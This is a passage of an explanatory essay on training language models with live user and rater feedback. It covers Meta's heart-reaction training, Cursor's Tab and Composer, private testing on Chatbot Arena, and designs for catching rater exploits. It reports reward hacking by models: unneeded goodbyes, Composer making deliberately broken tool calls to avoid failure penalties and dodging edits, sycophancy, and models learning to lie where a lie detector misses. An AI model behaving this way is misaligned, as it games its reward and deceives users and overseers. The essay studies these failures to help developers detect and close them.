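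Average approval can also be high while a few people are seriously harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized, and three died. These cases don't establish that training on user reactions caused the crises, and HH was available for only a few days. But an A/B test that averages over all its users could easily miss harm this rare. The simulations in which only 2% of users were vulnerable have the same problem.

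### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a much clearer record of training on user reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, which about one reply in a thousand gets.

Their reward model learned to predict hearts from a million logged examples. The researchers deliberately overrepresented hearts, which made up 10% of the examples. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the best one. It wrote about five million responses over roughly 10,000 steps of 128 prompts each, and none of these went to users in the training procedure they describe.

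This was therefore offline collection with a frozen reward model, even though the data came from live users. People saw the new models' outputs only afterward, in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Actual hearts, compared with the first model | | +9.7% | +28% |
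| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The gains carried over well from the reward model to people. Predicted scores rose by 18% for the milder version and 33% for the stronger one, both within the A/B test's margins of error (about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%). The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the reward model was trained on data with too many hearts. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval rose although nobody had judged the model's outputs during training.

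The most heavily optimized model began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes on every turn. Han and colleagues classify this as reward hacking. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Nobody measured whether people gave hearts to these unnecessary goodbyes. If they didn't, the reward model was wrong to score the goodbyes highly, because they accompany good endings but don't cause them. The goodbyes also explain little of the overall gain. Even if each extra "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, 2.1 percentage points more of such replies would raise hearts by only about 2%, compared with the measured 28%.

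Most of the increase seems to have come from a more cheerful tone, especially in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users liked this change, but it reduced helpfulness somewhat. Han and colleagues report a 16% drop in the stronger version's helpfulness score. That percentage is misleading because only differences between Bradley-Terry rewards matter. The gap of 0.25 means that the first model's answer would win a helpfulness comparison about 56% of the time, so the loss was modest.

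The researchers also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone. False answers could therefore become more common even as hearts increased sharply.

### Cursor's fast training loops

Cursor, an AI code editor, has much shorter feedback loops. Its Tab model suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on these choices.

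In simplified form, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The update is the basic policy gradient described earlier. Users supply the score directly instead of training a reward model, which makes Tab the closest of these systems to a score-based query attack on people. Rolling out a model and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, or about a dozen rounds a day, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests daily.

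The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and training mostly removed suggestions that people would have rejected. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, 1,000 suggestions from the old model would have led to 300 acceptances and 700 rejections, while the new model would make 790 suggestions, with about 303 accepted and 487 rejected.

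Programmers themselves would consider fewer interruptions an improvement. Jain reports no reward hacking, even though this loop is far faster than OpenAI's. Programmers can usually read all of a short suggestion before accepting it, which makes deception difficult. But Jain gives no independent measure of whether the accepted code was correct, so the lack of reported exploits is only weak evidence that there were none.

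Composer, another Cursor model, has more opportunities to mislead because it carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the team collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and runs automated tests before deploying each new version. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

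Cursor has disclosed two reward hacks by its model Composer. In one, Composer exploited how the training system handled tool calls, which it uses to read files or run commands. The system originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4. A discarded example has no effect on the update, much like a reward of zero, so the broken call does better. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

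Cursor's Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Tab has a similar incentive because it earns zero for showing nothing, but its developers wanted it to show nothing when its confidence was low.

Neither hack is a documented rater exploit. The broken calls kept failures out of the reward calculation; they didn't persuade anyone that the work was good. The questions also exploited a flaw in the reward rule, although users may well have found some of them useful. Reinforcement learning with simulated users could have found both flaws with the same rules.

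Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught, because users who want working code will object. They also say that training on older outputs would make overoptimization more likely, which is consistent with the simulations in which fresh labels corrected reward models. Their argument holds when users can see the fault. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so users might not notice a hidden bug in an edit until long after the reward had been calculated.

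### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

User votes can also shape a model without being used to train it. Chatbot Arena has users vote between anonymous models and publishes a ranking based on those votes. Before release, a company can privately test several versions there and launch the one voters like best.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about two million Chatbot Arena votes and sampled the site from January to March 2025. They found 27 private models from Meta, all tested in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google. Adding the site's separate ranking for models that handle images brings Meta's total to 43. The records don't show whether early votes influenced how Meta built later versions. If they didn't, Meta's testing was a single round of selection from a fixed set of candidates.

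The winner of such a contest leads for two reasons: it may really be better liked, and it may have been lucky. If the versions' true scores vary with standard deviation $\tau$ and each measured score has a chance error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's expected lead over the average version is

$$c_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} \;+\; c_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

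where the first term is real, the second is luck, and both kinds of variation follow normal distributions. The factor $c_N$ grows slowly with the number of versions and is about 2 for 27. If $\sigma$ is 10 points and the versions are identical, the winner leads by 20 points through luck alone. If instead $\tau$ is 20, it leads by about 45 points, of which 36 are real.

Singh and colleagues simulated the total gain but reported it inconsistently. One summary gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead to 64%. They also ran two small tests on the site itself.

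| What they submitted | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| The same model twice | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of a larger model | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

Arena, which operates the site, objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also notes that the two scores for the model submitted twice have overlapping margins of error, so chance can explain the gap between them.

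Arena's figure seems to describe gains from luck, while the estimate from Singh and colleagues also includes real differences in how much voters like each version. A rough calculation supports the size of Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched models, the chance error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would lead by about 14. New votes remove the gains from luck but leave those from real differences in appeal, including any advantage from a style that fools voters.

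Arena says any company may submit as many versions as its capacity allows. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena plans to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived. In a statement quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Arena also says it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This rule doesn't stop a company from releasing the version that scored highest, so luck can still raise the published score at first.

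Developers can also use the votes in training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of data from Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a set of Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena notes that the prompts were a fixed set and that no person judged the answers. The result suggests that a developer can adapt a model to the site's prompts using old data, but it doesn't show that voters were fooled.

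Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is closer to an example of optimizing for voters. It reached second place on Arena in April 2025, but people who used the public model found it worse than some lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on Arena may have been slightly different, "optimized for conversationality". The complaints were therefore probably about a different model from the one voters liked.

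Arena defends private testing on principle, saying in a statement reported by The Decoder that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". That is reasonable where voters can judge the answers. Finding out where they can't would require comparing the accuracy of winning and losing answers, which neither Arena's reply nor the study by Singh and colleagues does.

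## Can developers use fresh judgments to find and close exploits?

Online collection can also help defend against exploits, because people see the model's current outputs while developers can still correct labels, rewrite instructions or go back to an earlier version of the model. With a fixed dataset, people may not see what training has produced until someone tests the finished model.

This defense needs someone in the loop who can recognize the exploit. In the earlier example, raters preferred an exploit to an ordinary output 75% of the time. Suppose that a share $s$ of these comparisons now goes to people who recognize the exploit and choose it only 10% of the time. The exploit then wins

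$$0.75(1-s) + 0.10s = 0.75 - 0.65s$$

of its comparisons, so new labels count against it only if $s$ is above about 38%. If experts make 5% of the comparisons, the exploit still wins 72%. A few experts can't outvote the other raters, but they can alert developers, who can then discard the misleading labels or collect better ones.

### A dispute about corrective feedback

Adam Gleave's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that reward models and other "helper" systems are easy to exploit, and that a model trained on a helper's scores has an incentive to exploit it. The essay accepts that human feedback during training reduces the problem, but argues that the model may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick them.

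In the comments, another AI safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that a vulnerable reward model mainly means that training needs more labels. Gleave restated the argument as a cycle of exploitation and correction that should produce a robust reward model after enough repetitions. Greenblatt accepted most of this summary but said the reward model only has to be accurate about the current model's outputs, provided that new labels arrive often enough.

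Gleave partly agreed but thought the number of corrections might grow exponentially. Suppose a reward model wrongly rewards ten independent quirks, such as missing punctuation. Ten corrections are enough if each one teaches it to stop rewarding one quirk everywhere. But if every combination of quirks needs its own correction, ten quirks take $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ corrections, and twenty take more than a million. Greenblatt's lower bar makes this less daunting, because raters only need to correct the combinations that the policy writes.

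Gleave also called online RLHF "implicit adversarial training" and saw no reason for it to work better than explicit adversarial training, in which developers train a system on attacks against it. Explicit training makes systems harder to attack but still leaves them vulnerable.

He then proposed a more cautious procedure:

1. Train the model against the current reward model.
2. Have people label the resulting outputs, and update the reward model.
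3. Return the language model to its last checkpoint and repeat the training with the new reward model.
4. Move on once people approve of the results.

The final model would then never build on training that had rewarded bad behavior. Gleave expected this to take many more labels than ordinary RLHF. Greenblatt asked what it would add to safety, since he considered exploitation of the reward model inefficient but harmless. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behavior even briefly might create a tendency that later training would teach the model to hide, without removing it.

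The experiments by Wolf and colleagues partly support each side. Fresh labels greatly reduced overoptimization, as Greenblatt would expect, but continuing from an exploited model did lasting damage. They suspected the cause was a loss of variety in the outputs rather than concealment. Greenblatt also expected DPO to remove the concern about reward models, but later experiments showed overoptimization in DPO too.

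The two largely agreed about raters. Greenblatt said at the outset that online RLHF requires people to resist the model's attempts to fool them, which he considered a separate problem. Gleave said corrections stop working when outputs are too complex for people to judge. His rollback procedure has the same limit, because raters who fall for an exploit will approve the checkpoint.

### Large batches and close contact with raters

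OpenAI had problems with unreliable raters in its 2019 summarization experiments, when online collection left too little time for quality control. For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons to raters in large batches and worked with them directly. More than a third of the pairs in the final dataset included a summary from a model trained or selected using an earlier reward model, so raters still saw the effects of their own labels.

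The researchers first did the task themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters and drafted instructions. New raters then completed paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest raters.

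| Pairs compared | Raters agreed with researchers | Researchers agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from a small model before reinforcement learning | 77% | 73% |
| Hardest: two varied summaries from one model after reinforcement learning | About 65%, for the least proficient raters | About 65% |
| Easiest: a model's summary and a human-written one | About 85%, for the most proficient raters | About 80% |

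The 77% and 73% figures have margins of error of 2 and 4 points, so they don't show that raters were more reliable than researchers. They also come from summaries by a model that hadn't yet trained on the reward model's scores, and exploits are least likely to be common at that stage. Even researchers often disagreed about pairs of summaries from a single trained model, perhaps because the two were similar in quality. When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time.

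Combining labels also helped. On a subset of the training data, single raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time, while the most common choice of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. If every rater and researcher independently picked the right answer 83% of the time, any two of them would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three raters would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to that, so the raters may have had few shared errors that the researchers didn't also have. This calculation is rough because it treats every comparison as equally difficult, and it can't detect an exploit that fools both groups.

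The researchers investigated an apparent rater exploit on news articles and concluded that the raters were mostly right. As in 2019, raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary, with average scores of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. The researchers checked 143 comparisons and found 20 in which raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The 2019 raters' preference for copied sentences may therefore have been partly justified.

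Simple copying from Reddit posts did poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' raters, although the 2019 raters had strongly preferred it to human-written summaries. This is the best sign that the redesign closed an exploit. But the team had also removed posts with very short human-written summaries, which were usually poor, so copying was compared with better summaries. They also used larger models and first trained them on human-written summaries, which had reduced copying in 2019 as well. The improvement therefore can't be credited to better quality control alone.

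The team also watched for changes in the raters' standards. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model before reinforcement learning, and the raters' preferences on these stayed roughly constant. This check can reveal raters who become careless or change their criteria, but not an exploit that appears only in newer outputs.

### What slower rounds buy and what they cost

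With large batches, developers can inspect a whole round of labels before a reward model learns from them. If they find a misleading pattern, they can retrain the raters and collect the labels again. With continuous collection, the model may already have changed in response to the labels by the time developers find the pattern.

The drawback is that the reward model's errors go uncorrected for longer, so developers have to limit how far the language model moves in each round. Stiennon and colleagues' final models had KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their starting models, while the paper's examples of overoptimized summaries came from a model with a divergence of about 250.

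The loss from slower correction may be modest, since Wolf and colleagues found little further gain after three rounds. But an adaptive search also gets most of its advantage from the first few rounds. Unlike the Ladder, which reports only clear improvements, slower rounds don't withhold information from that search, so they help only if someone uses the extra time to examine the outputs.

### Searching for reward-model errors on purpose

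Developers can also look for exploits deliberately instead of waiting for training to find them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. The attacking model has to score higher on the target, $R_1$, than an average output of the starting model does. If it succeeds, it earns

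$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

where $R_2$ is the second reward model and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. The search thus favors outputs that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. The researchers tested it on three leading reward models. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced an output, compared 50 pairs per method. An attack succeeded if the judge preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower.

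| Target | Outputs it overrated | Success, judged by people | Success, judged by Llama 405B | Success of ordinary overoptimization, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repetitions of the prompt | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Text without punctuation | 79% | 82% | 18% |

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary response, marked the ordinary response as preferred and retrained the model from scratch with about 1,000 such pairs. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. This is some evidence against the exponential growth that Gleave feared, because at most a few thousand corrections protected against many possible outputs. But the test used the same kind of attack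 as the training, so a different search might still find errors.

In ordinary training, language models also kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps with the repaired reward models as with a conventional one, according to automated judges. In simulations with a gold judge, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

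Adv-RM finds errors in the reward model, since it is designed to find outputs that people reject. A rater exploit would usually score well on both reward models, because both learned from people with the same weakness. With $\lambda = 10$, gibberish that scores 3 on the target and −3 on the second model gives the attacker a reward of $3 + 30 = 33$. A polished wrong answer that scores 3 on both gives $3 - 30 = -27$, so the search moves away from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss bad outputs that all the reward models score highly.

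Bukharin and colleagues didn't try it, but a search for rater exploits could use the same formula with different reward models. Developers would train the target on ordinary raters' judgments and the second model on judgments from experts with more time, so the attacker would look for outputs that raters approve and experts reject. People would still have to check the results, because the attacker could also exploit errors in the second model.

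### Designs aimed at raters' own errors

| Design | What it offers | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts audit a random sample in each round | An estimate of how often raters approve bad outputs | The experts miss the exploit, or nobody acts on their findings |
| New raters judge the model but don't train it | A check for exploits that work only on the original raters | The new raters share the weakness |
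| Developers revise the instructions | A reason to penalize a known exploit | Nobody has noticed the exploit, or raters can't check for it |
| Developers limit the number of rounds | Less time for an exploit to spread | Corrections stop too |
| Raters get better information | Labels that count against the exploit | The model finds an exploit that the information doesn't reveal |

A small expert audit can find an exploit that is spreading. In the earlier example, the exploit's share of outputs rose from 0.1% to 0.9% and then 7.5% over the first three rounds. If experts check 100 random outputs per round, their chance of seeing it is 10% in the first round, about 60% in the second and nearly 100% in the third. Developers can also measure an exploit's effect on raters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training raised readers' approval of wrong answers by 24 percentage points. With 100 wrong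 answers from each model, the margin of error on that difference would be about 13 points.

The auditor has to be better than the raters at spotting the fault. Automated auditors are cheap, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the Llama-Nemotron reward model, while people confirmed 83%. Developers also have to act on the result. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite a warning from its staff.

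Held-out raters help only if they don't share the original raters' weakness, and the users in OpenAI's A/B test apparently did share it. Held-out raters also lose some independence if developers use their verdicts to choose settings or decide when to stop a run. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes the same point about testing tools and compares the effect to researchers overfitting a test set.

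Developers can try to close an exploit by revising the instructions they give raters. The 2019 instructions didn't mention copying. Raters on the next project were told to put the essence of a post first, ahead of clarity and accuracy. A 2026 experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that written criteria can slightly change how sycophantic a model becomes. But the experiment used a language model as the judge, and human raters can forget or ignore instructions.

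**Limits on rounds.** Stopping after three rounds would have made little difference in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. In Hahm and colleagues' relabeling experiment, however, it would have missed most of the correction, which came in the last two of the five rounds. A fixed limit is therefore less useful than deciding whether to stop after auditing each round.

Giving raters more information can solve the problem outright, as it did when OpenAI drew lines on the evaluators' view of the simulated robot. For text, one proposal is to give raters a lie detector, a classifier that flags deceptive responses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a method called SOLiD, in which experts label a few responses as truthful or deceptive, a detector learns from those labels, and ordinary raters use the detector while comparing responses. If the model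 doesn't adapt to the detector, this takes fewer expert labels than assigning experts to random examples.

But the model may adapt to the detector. The paper points out that the best strategy is still to deceive whenever the detector misses the lie and the rater likes the response. Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are deceptive and the detector catches 90% of them, always missing the same kinds. Raters prefer an undetected lie to an honest answer three to one, and prefer an honest answer to a detected lie by the same margin. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the weight of undetected lies by 9 relative to honest answers and divides that of detected lies by 9. Undetected lies rise from 2% to 18% of outputs, while detected ones fall from 18% to 2%. The model still lies in 20% of its outputs, but the detector now catches only 10% of those lies.

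A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), tested a cheaper version that rejects every flagged response instead of asking experts to relabel it. When the detector caught at least 90% of deceptive responses, both versions ended with roughly 10–20% undetected deception. With detectors that caught more lies, reward models had a weaker preference for undetected deception, and the language models trained on them deceived less. The method works only if the detector's training data covers the kinds of output it later judges. Online collection keeps changing those outputs, so developers would probably need fresh expert labels to keep the detector up to date.
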